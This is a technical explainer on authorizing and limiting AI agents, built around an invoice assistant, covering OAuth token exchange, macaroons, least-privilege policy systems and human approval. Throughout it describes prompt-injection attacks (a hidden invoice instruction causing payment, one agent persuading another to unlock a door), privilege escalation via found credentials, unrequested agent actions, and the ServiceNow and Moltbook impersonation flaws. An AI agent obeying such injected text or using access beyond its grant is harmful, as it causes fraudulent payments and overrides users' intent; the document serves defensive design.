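*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a February 2026 paper sent to the Internet Engineering Task Force's OAuth mailing list, describes how a dishonest program could create a false record of delegation. Suppose Dana's company also has a reporting agent that works only for the finance director. An intruder who controls the orchestrator obtains the reporting agent's credential and presents it to the identity provider with Dana's token. Both are genuine, so unless the provider checks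 whether they belong together, it issues a token showing the reporting agent as acting for Dana, though she never authorized it to.

The false entry is the current actor, so ignoring earlier actors doesn't solve this. The payment system would need some other reason to reject the reporting agent. If it does, the only harm is a misleading log at the identity provider. If it gives the reporting agent special treatment, the intruder gets that treatment too.

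The paper calls the weakness critical for systems that use the chain to make decisions or keep audit records. That seems too strong for most companies, because the intruder must already control one agent and hold another's credential, and could do a good deal of harm with those alone. The paper reports no real attack of this kind. It cites a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's identity service, where a service accepted actor tokens without checking which customer they came from. That case shows developers can mishandle actor tokens, but it involved a different missing check.

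A company can reduce the risk with a claim called *may_act*, which lists who may act for the subject. If Dana's token lists only the orchestrator, the identity provider should refuse the reporting agent's credential. The claim doesn't help if the listed program is itself under attack. The company can also keep its own record of each hand-over and compare incoming chains with it, or reject any chain in which the permissions grow.

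Two proposals would make the chain more reliable. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check the path across several token exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to write the actor claim in different kinds of token and to mark what type of principal each actor is, so that a service could tell whether it was dealing with an agent or a person.

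A more complete chain also discloses more. Flanagan (2026) warns in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that services could combine such records to link a person's activities and perhaps learn the person's goal. An outside payment company does not need to know which internal agents handled Dana's request. Prasad and colleagues allow for this with versions that disclose only part of the path. A company that uses a partial version should keep the full path in its own records so investigators can still find it.

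### Credentials that can only be narrowed

Token exchange depends on the identity provider to narrow the permissions at each hop. The holder of an attenuating credential can narrow its permissions without asking anyone, but can't widen them again. Google researchers introduced the best-known kind, the *macaroon*, in 2014. It relies on a function *H* that combines a secret with a message to produce a short code from which nobody can recover the secret.

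Suppose the payment system issues a macaroon to the orchestrator, which adds two restrictions before passing it on:

1. The payment system combines its secret key *K* with an identification number to produce *t*₀ = *H*(*K*, number).
2. The orchestrator adds "North invoices only" and replaces *t*₀ with *t*₁ = *H*(*t*₀, "North invoices only").
3. It adds "at most €2,000" and replaces *t*₁ with *t*₂ = *H*(*t*₁, "at most €2,000").
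4. The payments agent receives the number, both restrictions and *t*₂.
5. The payment system uses *K* to repeat the calculation. If it gets *t*₂, the restrictions are intact, and it checks the payment against each of them.

The payments agent can't remove the €2,000 limit without *t*₁, which it never received. It can add a third restriction, for instance that the macaroon works only for one invoice, and give the result to another agent. But the orchestrator still has the earlier version, so an intruder there isn't bound by the later limits. A basic macaroon is a bearer token, and it shows which restrictions apply but not who added them. A macaroon can replace the scope in Dana's chain, but the company would still need a record of the actors.

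Zhou and Zhang describe two research designs for agents that build on narrowing. AIP uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to particular calls. In Dana's case, that could limit a credential to one payment request. CAPMAS selects permissions by comparing their meaning with the task, then puts them in a macaroon so that later agents can't expand them.

CAPMAS enforces limits more reliably than it sets them. The macaroon enforces its limits mathematically, but a model may choose them. If the model takes "deal with this invoice" to include payment, the macaroon will carry a payment right that Dana never intended to give. Attenuation only prevents permissions from growing after that first choice, so the choice needs a fixed rule or a person's approval whenever money is involved.

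### Tokens for one transaction or another company

*Transaction tokens* are a proposal for chains within one organization. When a request arrives, a central service replaces the user's access token with a short-lived signed token that records who asked and the details of the transaction. In Dana's case, the details would be the invoice number and the €1,800 amount. Each internal service passes the token along and checks its own work against it. Forwarding is safe here because the token's audience is the company's whole internal system, and services outside that system should reject it.

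The method works best if the details are known at the start. Dana's request to pay one invoice fits well, but "sort out the overdue invoices" doesn't, because the assistant has to find the invoices first. The company could issue a token for reading them and a new one for each payment.

The *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* deals with a chain that crosses into another company. (JWT stands for JSON Web Token, a common format for signed claims.) Suppose the assistant needs to read Dana's receipts in an outside expense service:

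1. The assistant sends proof of Dana's login to her company's identity provider and asks for access to the expense service.
2. The identity provider checks whether the company allows this connection. If so, it issues a signed statement addressed to the expense service's identity provider.
3. The assistant presents the statement there and receives an access token for the expense service.

Dana doesn't have to approve a separate request, and her company can see and refuse the connection. At Vercel, by contrast, one employee's approval gave an outside assistant broad access. The method requires the expense service to trust the company's identity provider, and it provides no proof of what happens if the expense service passes the work to its own agent.

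| Method | What it adds to a chain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | A new token for each hop, which can name user and agent | Published on the standards track in January 2020 |
| MCP authorization | Tokens for one tool server, with no forwarding | Revision of 28 July 2026 |
| Transaction tokens | Fixed details of one transaction | Still in development in August 2026, according to NIST |
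| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Access to another company's service under the first company's rules | "Emerging" in August 2026, according to NIST |
| Verifiable actor chains | Rules for checking the path | Individual draft of 15 June 2026, due to expire on 17 December |
| OAuth actor profile | Consistent actor claims | Individual draft of 30 April 2026, with an expiry date of 1 November |
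| Macaroons | Restrictions that later holders can't remove | Established technique, separate from OAuth |
| AIP and CAPMAS | Narrowed credentials for agents | Research designs |

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Drafts expire after about six months unless the authors replace them, so expiry doesn't mean that the group rejected the idea. Prasad and colleagues named one working group on their April version and a different one on their June version, so it isn't yet settled which group would handle the proposal. A company that adopts it now will probably have to change its software later.

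In November 2026, the organization's meeting in San Francisco included a session on how agents use delegation and how to trace their actions. Flanagan reports that participants at another session discussed a more basic ambiguity in OAuth, where a client identifier may refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. If 50 copies of the payments agent are running and one has read a malicious invoice, an actor claim containing only "payments agent" doesn't identify which copy read it.

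### Extending existing identity systems or replacing them

Otsuka and colleagues disagree with NIST about how much of this problem existing standards can solve. In their post for NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo call today's standards and practices the foundation for secure agent protocols. They accept that the standards need to develop, but argue that companies can already issue narrow tokens for a single audience and that many early deployments have repeated old mistakes.

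Otsuka and colleagues argue that extending identity systems designed for people cannot be enough. A person has a lasting body, features others can check, and legal rights and duties. An agent has no legal standing of its own, its instructions can change between login and action, the same input can lead to different outputs, and many copies can run at once. They conclude that agents need an identity system designed from first principles.

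Their own ratings give some support to each position. They assessed ten standards, proposals and guidelines, and rated only one group, the workload identity standards SPIFFE and WIMSE, as ready for use. They rated OAuth "partial" because it handles one hop well but has no method for several, and they failed SAML, an older standard for logging in through a browser. NIST wants to build on both SPIFFE, which was made for software, and OAuth, which was made for programs that act for people, so it is not simply proposing to treat agents as human users.

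South's assessment falls between the two. He finds that OAuth works well if an agent stays within one organization and works while the user is present. It may fall short when a task crosses organizations, continues after the user has left or serves several people with different permissions. For example, if Dana and a colleague from the South region share the assistant in one chat, a token naming Dana doesn't determine whether the assistant may post a North invoice where the colleague can read it.

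| Requirement | What exists now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prove which program is calling | SPIFFE and other workload identity | Agreement on when to identify each running copy |
| Show that an agent acts for a user | Token exchange with an actor claim | Consistent use across token types |
| Keep a token at one service | Audience restriction | Support from every identity provider |
| Limit a token to one operation | Rich Authorization Requests | Services that understand and enforce the details |
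| Prove every hop in a long chain | A company's own records | A finished common standard |
| Cross into another company | User consent through OAuth | A finished standard for company-controlled access |
| Serve several users at once | Separate tokens and custom rules | A widely used protocol |
| Show that the action fits the user's intention | Approval of a specific operation | A reliable automatic check |

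Most of the missing pieces in the first six rows look like ordinary standards work, and several drafts already address them. Much of the dispute over the last row is about whether it belongs to identity at all. Otsuka and colleagues define AI identity as a continuing relationship between what an agent is declared to be and what it is observed to do. Under that definition, a credential can never establish identity by itself, because the issuer creates it before the agent acts. NIST uses the narrower traditional meaning, in which identity supports access decisions.

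A comparison with people favours the narrower meaning. A company can't tell from an employee's login whether the employee will commit fraud, so it usually limits what each person can spend and checks the accounts rather than looking for a new kind of login. Otsuka and colleagues reasonably reply that an employee who commits fraud can lose a job or go to prison, while an agent can't. That is a reason to set stricter limits on agents and to make a person or company answerable for them, but it doesn't show that token exchange or workload identity needs replacing.

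Readers who commented on NIST's post raised the more practical objection that an agent may receive valid permission at the start of a task, then change tools or hand part of the work to another agent, until the work no longer matches what the user allowed. Another commenter argued that every company in a chain also has to trust the operators and key systems behind each agent. Some commenters promote competing products, but both concerns apply to Dana's chain. Token exchange lets the identity provider recheck permissions at each hop, though the provider can't detect the task drifting between exchanges.

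#### NIST's project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) plans to test how well existing standards can handle delegation to AI agents. A February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a laboratory demonstration with commercial products, followed by a practice guide. The standards under consideration include OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP. The work would start with agents inside organizations and exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it may at first help little with the hardest chains of agents that cross companies.

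*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and still calls the demonstration "planned". NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page, which uses "SI" (super intelligence) for AI, announces a summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis. NIST published its second blog post on the subject, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on 27 October.

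On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced the final version of its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. The one-hour limit on access tokens discussed earlier comes from the draft, so companies that must follow the guidelines should check the final text.

### Valid authority and unwanted actions

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something its user didn't ask for. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers on the security of coding agents and similar systems. One line of research found that agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. None of the access-control papers in the review dealt with this. The figure is the top of a range, so it is a poor guide to how often an invoice assistant would do the same, but it shows that the problem can occur without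 an attacker.

The tokens in Dana's chain limit the damage an attacker can do but don't prevent it. Suppose a supplier sends a fraudulent North invoice for €1,900 with a hidden instruction to pay it. Dana asks only for a summary, but token 1 also includes her payment right. If the model follows the instruction, the orchestrator and the payments agent make their token exchanges as usual, and all six of the payment system's checks pass. The tokens have reduced the most that one such invoice can cost from €10,000 to €2,000. The log correctly lists Dana, the orchestrator and the payments agent, but it doesn't show that the instruction came from the supplier.

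## Limiting what an agent may do and closing paths to higher privileges

The assistant was able to pay the fraudulent €1,900 invoice because Dana's token included her right to make payments, although she had asked only for a summary. Her company can prevent such payments by giving the assistant only the permissions each task needs and checking how it uses them. To do that, the company has to know how an agent comes to use more authority than anyone intended. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, calls this problem "identity and privilege abuse" in its list for AI agents.

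*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request. This is stricter than the usual definition because it covers a payment that Dana has the right to make but didn't ask for.

### Five paths to higher privileges

#### A confused deputy

Norm Hardy introduced the term in a 1988 paper about a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The directory also held the computer company's billing file. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

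This can happen whenever a program uses its own permissions to act on a name or value that its caller supplied, and nothing checks whether the caller is allowed to do the same. In a payment system, that value might be the number of the bank account to pay.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three popular packages for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent can call, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are allowed. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain's standard code changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. Developers can add this check themselves, so a product built with these packages isn't necessarily vulnerable.

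The same paper reports how often models attempted a forbidden action when an injected instruction presented it as part of the user's task. Across 27 models, the average was 60.3% for cheaper models and 18.9% for flagship models, although one flagship made no attempts. The attack's wording also mattered, as Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, never followed a crude injection but followed 57.1% of the task-related ones. The tests blocked every attempt, so these rates don't measure successful theft.

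#### An orchestrator account broader than its users' rights

The invoice assistant's service account gives Dana this path to higher privileges. The same path exists wherever several users share an account that has all the permissions they collectively need and no later check enforces each person's own limits.

Hosted assistants can have a milder form of the problem. A connector links an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude to one user's account at another service, so it doesn't expose other people's private accounts. It may still be able to do more than the product offers. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, compared the permissions that connectors requested with the smallest set their listed functions needed, and found six connectors with too many:

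| Connector | Operations allowed | Operations allowed by the smallest sufficient permissions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT to Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT to Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT to Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude to Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude to Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT presented its Gmail and Calendar connectors as read-only, but their permissions allowed it to change and delete emails and events. Claude's Google Drive connector also had an extra permission, but it was optional. These findings date from December 2025, and either company may have changed its connectors since. An administrator can check for extra permissions by comparing those on the consent screen with the functions the connector lists.

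#### A right to attach or assume a stronger cloud role

If an agent is allowed to start virtual machines and attach any cloud role to them, it can start one with an administrator's role and run its own commands there. The agent's own role hasn't changed, but it can now do whatever an administrator can.

In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) note that Amazon's cloud separates the right to start a machine from the right to give it a role. Google's cloud likewise requires permission to impersonate a service account before anyone can attach it. These safeguards fail if an administrator grants an agent both rights without limiting which roles it may attach.

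A right to edit permissions is just as powerful. Microsoft reports that Storm-2949, the group that lacked permission to add a credential to a service principal, also ran a script on a virtual machine and tried to use the machine's identity to read a secret store. That attempt failed for the same reason. But one of the employee accounts the group had taken over was an Owner of that kind of store, which allowed the group to change the store's access settings. It read dozens of secrets within four minutes.

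#### A secret found during a task

The secrets that Storm-2949 read included database logins and, Microsoft believes, the credentials for the company's main web application. The group's original permissions had not given it access to that application.

An agent can take the same path without an intruder. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still find forgotten credentials and use them to reach its goal. The agent needs only a readable secret, such as a stored payment key, that still works and gives access to something outside the agent's own permissions.

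#### One agent persuading another

Ji and colleagues demonstrated this path in a simulated home. The user installs a search agent from an outside source, with hidden instructions to have the front door unlocked before every search. The search agent can't control the lock, so it sends a message to all the other agents, and the lock agent opens the door.

This works because the lock agent uses its tools for any agent that asks, without checking whether the user wanted the door open. The researchers got the same result with a benign search agent by putting the instruction in a page it retrieved. They also reproduced the attack in two other multi-agent systems. They report case studies but no success rate, because no large benchmark existed for such attacks.

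### Permit only what the user, the agent and the task all allow

For the invoice assistant, one change closes each path:

| Path | Change |
|---|---|
| Confused deputy | The payment system checks the supplier's bank account against a list kept by the finance team |
| Broad orchestrator account | The invoice system applies Dana's permissions to her requests |
| Stronger cloud role | The software loses any right to attach roles or edit permissions |
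| Secret found during a task | The cloud role loses access to the secret store, except for any secret the software needs |
| Persuasion by another agent | The payments agent acts only on a token that names Dana and includes a payment right |

The rule *P* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *S*, which limits a token to what the user, the agent and the task all allow, should also govern cloud roles and stored secrets. With Dana's rights to read North invoices and pay them up to €2,000 each, it gives these results:

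| Dana's request | What the assistant asks for | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize one North invoice | Reading that invoice | Reading that invoice |
| Show all overdue invoices | Reading invoices of four regions | Reading North invoices |
| Pay a North invoice for €1,800 | Reading it and paying €1,800 | Reading it and paying €1,800 |
| Pay a North invoice for €2,500 | Reading it and paying €2,500 | Reading it |
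| Retry a failed payment | Reading a stored payment key | Nothing |

Token exchange alone left Dana with an effective authority of 14 permissions, 12 of them secrets. Removing the secrets leaves 2. A summary doesn't need her payment right, so limiting permissions to that task leaves 1, and the fraudulent €1,900 payment would fail.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) replayed the same requests under different credentials to measure what such limits do once an attacker has misled an agent. Broad credentials allowed 1,649 requests outside the task, while three narrower designs allowed none. The experiment supplied the correct limits in advance, so it is evidence that narrow permissions work but not that a company can always choose them correctly.

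Choosing *S*, the permissions for the task, is the hardest part. If a model chooses them after reading an invoice, an instruction hidden in the invoice can lead it to include a payment right. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before the model reads any project files or tool results. Any agents started later get permissions within that ceiling. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes adding a list of forbidden combinations. For example, Dana's company might decide that no task may both read secrets and send messages to outsiders.

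*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions, because two sets can both be minimal although neither contains the other. For example, the assistant could summarize an invoice by opening it in the invoice system or by reading a copy in Dana's email. Which is less intrusive depends on what else each permission reveals.

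The choice of plan therefore matters as much as the choice of permissions. Zhou and Zhang recommend that an agent first look for a plan that works within its existing permissions and ask for more only if it finds none. A plan that sends every invoice to an outside analysis service may need every permission it requests but is still a bad plan if the assistant could do the job without the service.

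### Grant rights when needed and let them lapse

*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes making incorrect calls from holding permissions for too long, which an agent can do even if all its calls are correct. Dana's payment at 9:00 may be proper, but the assistant has no reason to keep its permission to make payments until the afternoon.

According to Rashidi's review, a research system called PORTICO issues a temporary permission for each part of a task and withdraws it when that part ends. MiniScope ties permissions to a conversation. The user can allow something once, for the session or always, and session permissions expire when the session ends.

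If Dana pays three invoices a day and the assistant holds the payment right for two minutes each time, that is six minutes of an eight-hour day, or about 1%. A hidden instruction that the assistant reads during the other 99% can't cause a payment. Short grants help less when the instruction is in the invoice Dana is paying, because the assistant may read it while holding the right. In that case, the company needs to check what the assistant does with the right.

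### Check each tool call with its arguments

Rich Authorization Requests can limit a token to particular arguments, which are the values a program supplies with a call, such as an amount or a recipient. But *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that each call then needs its own permission and that the user might have to confirm every step. Software placed between the agent and its tools can check the arguments without asking the user each time.

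Mellafe Zuvic's checking program, ScopeGate, would handle a payment in this order:

1. It confirms that the company's policy covers this tool.
2. It compares values such as the supplier's account number with an approved list.
3. It checks that the amount is an ordinary number between zero and the limit.
4. It requires a unique key for the payment, so that a repeated request can't pay twice.
5. It refuses the payment if any check fails or causes an error.

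An earlier version of the third check had a bug, even though the check looks simple. It tested whether a value exceeded the limit, but that test is false for the special value "not a number", so the program let it through. The corrected version blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that adapted to each refusal. It also accepted all ten legitimate calls in a separate test. The program's developer ran these tests, and they were small.

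The approved list has to come from a source the model can't influence. If the model could add suppliers, a hidden instruction could make it add the attacker's account and then pay that account. The check can't detect a false invoice from a genuine supplier, because the supplier's account would be on the list.

An agent's tool-call arguments need checking even when its steps are fixed in advance. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL, a research design that plans its tool calls from the user's request alone, before reading any untrusted text. In one test, a homeowner asked it to give their daughter access to the house, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker had added another ID to the message. CaMeL carried out the planned steps in the right order but gave access to the attacker.

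Lists of allowed actions are safer than lists of forbidden ones. Rashidi describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands found on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of them could be bypassed, depending on the method, because the same command can usually take many forms.

Checks can also cover the data a tool returns. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* extends least privilege to the amount of data returned to the model. When Dana wants a summary, the invoice tool could leave out the supplier's bank details, so the assistant would not have them to reveal.

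### Recheck when the agent gains resources or the work outlasts its approval

During a task, an agent may acquire a new credential, computer or account that no one considered at the start. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that may spend $20 on one computer with read-only access. The order, price and delivery are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential. Their design divides the acquisition into six steps:

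1. The agent proposes to acquire the resource.
2. The authorization system reserves any money or quota required.
3. It sends the order to the provider.
4. It places the result in quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
5. It finds out from the provider's records what the resource can do.
6. It releases the resource only if those abilities fit the task's limits.

A spending limit wouldn't stop an agent from signing up for four free workers under different names when its task allows only one. A refund for a cancelled order returns the money but can leave the new credential working.

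The design accepted all 20 legitimate sequences in its main test and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another 18 trials, it controlled access to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both legitimate requests completed, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized start. Zhu and Wang wrote the test cases themselves, so the results are better evidence of whether the software follows its design than of how it would handle a new attack. The design also depends on the provider describing its resources accurately.

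Permissions can also become outdated before a task runs. Suppose Dana approves a payment at 9:00 and the assistant schedules it for the evening. By then, Dana may have changed jobs, or the supplier may have reported that its bank account was stolen. The payment system should check her rights and the supplier's details again right before it sends the money.

Several agents can together exceed a limit even if each stays within its own. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorizes the purchase of one item, but the agent passes the job to two others, each of which is allowed to buy one. To prevent a double purchase, the system has to check the remaining quantity and reserve it in a single step that no other agent can interrupt.

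Retries are harder to control with agents than with scripts. If a request to pay a supplier €1,800 times out, a script sends the same request again, and the payment system can recognize the duplicate. An agent may make a new plan and send two payments of €900 instead. Neither matches the first request, so if the original payment went through, the supplier receives €3,600. The payment system can prevent this by adding up all payments made under the same invoice number.

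### How policy systems perform in tests

Progent, SEAgent and MiniScope are research systems that automate some of these controls. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use a language model to write rules for each task, covering both tools and arguments. The model writes the first rules from the user's request alone. It may propose changes as the agent learns more, and a separate program compares the old and new rules. If *A*(*R*) is the set of calls that rules *R* allow, the program accepts new rules *R′* automatically only when

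*A*(*R′*) ⊆ *A*(*R*).

The new rules may therefore remove permissions without approval, but adding any requires it. A hidden instruction may cause the model to propose a broader rule, but it can't manipulate the comparison program in the same way because that program doesn't use a language model.

SEAgent, the system by Ji and colleagues, tracks where information has come from. An administrator labels each tool, agent and document store, for example as trusted or unfiltered. SEAgent then draws a graph of the information passing between them and blocks paths that match a rule. One rule blocks sensitive actions after an agent reads unfiltered outside content. Another would have stopped the search agent from getting the door unlocked.

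MiniScope looks for the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers every call in a plan. It gives each scope *i* a cost *c*ᵢ, equal to the number of operations the scope allows, and sets *x*ᵢ to 1 if it grants the scope and 0 if it doesn't. It then minimizes

Σ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

on the condition that every call has at least one scope that allows it. Suppose the assistant needs to list invoices and download one. Scope A allows listing and commenting, and scope B allows listing, downloading and checking a status. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately would select both, at a cost of 5. MiniScope would select only B, at a cost of 3, and the assistant would not get the right to comment. Language models given the same job chose permissions that allowed on average 3% to 119% more operations than necessary, depending on the model and task.

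The main attack test, AgentDojo, gives agents banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, and hides hostile instructions in the data they read. ASB covers ten other kinds of agent. In these results, "attack success" is the share of attacks that achieved their goal:

| System | Test | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Effect on useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Task completion stayed about the same |
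| Progent | ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | Task completion stayed about the same |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0% | Not reported for this test |
| SEAgent | API-Bank, without attacks | Not tested | Not tested | Correct calls fell from 79.3% to 71.3% on two-tool tasks and rose slightly on others |
| MiniScope | Synthetic requests for ten applications | Not tested | Not tested | Tasks took 1–6% longer |

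Progent's 1.0% attack success rate is impressive because the test automatically approved every wider rule, as a careless user might. Even the first set of rules alone reduced attack success to 2.5%. Most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones, so a person could also have missed them.

SEAgent's zero is harder to interpret because the tests of attacks and useful work used different tasks. On API-Bank, SEAgent wrongly blocked 5.1% of tasks with three or more tools. In both cases, the agent had read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so the new label would also let an attacker's instruction through.

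Dana's company would have the same difficulty. If it labelled suppliers' invoices as unfiltered outside content, SEAgent's standard rule would block every payment after the agent read an invoice. If it labelled them as trusted, an instruction hidden in an invoice could lead to a payment. A check on the supplier and the amount would suit this job better.

Rashidi's review mentions a similarly strong result for another system, the Open Agent Passport, which reduced attack success from 74.6% to zero under a strict policy. Such figures mean little without a measure of lost work, since a system that blocked everything would also reduce attack success to zero. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends also measuring wrongly refused requests and the burden on users. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* also reports a limited AgentDojo test, in which its agents completed few of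 the useful tasks.

The three systems also leave different gaps:

| System | What it trusts | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | The user's request, the meaning of each tool and the person who approves wider rules | Harm done through permitted calls, misleading answers, and built-in tools that bypass it |
| SEAgent | The labels, and the tools themselves | Dangerous actions that no rule covers, which it allows by default |
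| MiniScope | The user's decisions and the services' documentation | A different recipient or amount within the same scope |

SEAgent's design also assumes that an agent escalates its privileges only when hostile text leads it to. But an agent could find a payment key while trying to finish an ordinary task, without any hostile text, and any rule that stopped it from using the key would do so by chance.

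### What human approval can and can't do

A person can catch an action that is technically allowed but makes no sense. In *MiniScope*'s example, a user asks an agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope prompts the user to grant full access to the mailbox. The user, who wanted only a reply, has a clear reason to refuse.

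Human review can work very well under good conditions. When a person checked Progent's initial rules and every proposed expansion of them, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. But that person's job was to remove inappropriate rules, and a busy employee may pay less attention.

People also approve things they shouldn't. Microsoft concluded with high confidence that Storm-2949 got into employees' accounts by starting password resets and persuading the employees to approve the login prompts. The group then reset their passwords and registered its own device. NIST compares agents' requests to the login prompts that attackers send repeatedly until someone approves one to make them stop. If almost every request is harmless and refusing it delays the work, people learn to click "allow" without reading. NIST gives no measured approval rates for agents, so it is unclear how quickly this happens.

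The number of prompts depends on which actions require approval. Zhu and colleagues found that in 2025, Claude required approval for every call to a custom tool server, while OpenAI's Codex required it only for riskier actions such as network access. Connectors required approval once, when the user set them up. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope needed confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. At those rates, Dana would see 7 to 24 prompts a day if she made 40 requests. A user simulated by a language model had to confirm four times as often when every operation needed its own permission.

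Progent requests approval less often because it automatically applies rule changes that reduce permissions. Only 6% of its rule changes on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval. A person who sees few prompts, each for a real increase in permissions, has more reason to read them.

Approving a whole plan can reduce the number of approval prompts further. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to pay three invoices, and each payment takes four calls: finding the invoice, opening it, looking up the supplier and paying. If she had to approve every call, she would see 12 prompts, nine of them for harmless steps. If she approves the plan instead, she sees one prompt listing the three suppliers and amounts, which she can compare with what she expected.

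The assistant doesn't know the amounts until it has read the invoices, so at the start it could only plan to "pay what is due", which would give Dana nothing specific to check. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing limited exploration first. The assistant would read the North invoices without permission to pay them, then present the exact payments for approval.

By then, the assistant has read text from outsiders, so a hidden instruction may have affected the plan. The approval screen should take each supplier's name and account from the company's records, not from the assistant's description. The payment system must also enforce the approved details. Otherwise, the assistant could show Dana one plan and carry out another.

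SEAgent's "Always allow this pattern" option creates a permanent exception that takes priority over its other rules, so a single careless approval can do lasting damage. For payments, Dana's company would do better to remove that option and have each approval expire when the task ends.

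## Checking that an agent is the agent it claims to be

The limits on Dana's assistant all depend on Dana being the person making the request and on each call reaching the program her company chose. An impostor can get around these conditions with a stolen token, but may not need one if the receiver accepts a name, an email address or a description without checking it.

| Impostor | What the receiver relies on | How that fails | Check that repairs it |
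|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider posing as a user to an agent platform | An email address that a connected service passes on | Anyone who knows the address can send it | The user logs in before the platform links the accounts |
| Attacker posing as an agent to other agents | The agent's token or its published description | A thief copies the token, or the attacker publishes a false description | A description signed with an approved key, and proof of identity at each call |
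| False tool server posing as a genuine one | The tool's name and description | The attacker copies the name, or changes a tool after its approval | Signed tool definitions with version numbers |
| Agent visiting a website as if it were a person | Browser details and the customer's login | The agent can present both | Signed requests and a separate credential for the agent |

### An outsider posing as a user

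Large organizations use ServiceNow's software to run internal services such as IT support. Employees can reach its chatbot from other programs like Slack, and ServiceNow later added channels that let outside AI agents reach its own agents. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that a stranger could use these channels to act as any user.

The flaw, CVE-2025-12420, combined two mistakes. ServiceNow had shipped every customer the same fixed secret for authenticating outside programs. Once a program had presented that secret, the channel linked the program to whichever user account matched the email address in its message. The owner of that address didn't have to log in, so multi-factor authentication was never triggered.

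The channels could also start AI agents, including a sample agent that could create records in any table. Posing as an administrator, Costello had this agent create a new account and give it the administrator role. The agent asked for confirmation before each step. Costello couldn't see the questions, but he could still send approvals under the administrator's name. Requiring a person's approval doesn't prevent this unless the platform verifies who is approving.

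ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 30 October, a week after AppOmni reported it, by changing the secret and removing the sample agent. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that attackers had used it, and the public vulnerability record at GCVE lists exploitation as "none".

A new secret solves the problem only until someone steals it. AppOmni therefore recommends multi-factor authentication whenever the platform links an outside identity to an account. Administrators need to test that this works, because changing the setting has no effect unless the linking script also runs the check. They should also switch off unused agents, since Costello's method could reach any active agent, even one that nobody had deployed to a channel.

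If Dana's company let employees use the invoice assistant from a chat program, Dana should likewise log in through the company's identity provider when she connects her chat account. The assistant can use her email address to find her account, but the address doesn't prove that she is the one typing.

### An attacker posing as another agent

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that became popular in early 2026. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a badly configured database that let anyone read the tokens of 1.5 million registered agents and post as any of them. Outsiders could also edit existing posts, which let them put hidden instructions in front of thousands of agents. Wiz reported the problem on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last hole about three hours later.

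Even a Moltbook token that nobody had stolen showed only that its holder had access to a registered account. The 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. A researcher at Tenable, another security company, joined by posing as a bot, as described in *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook so you don’t have to*.

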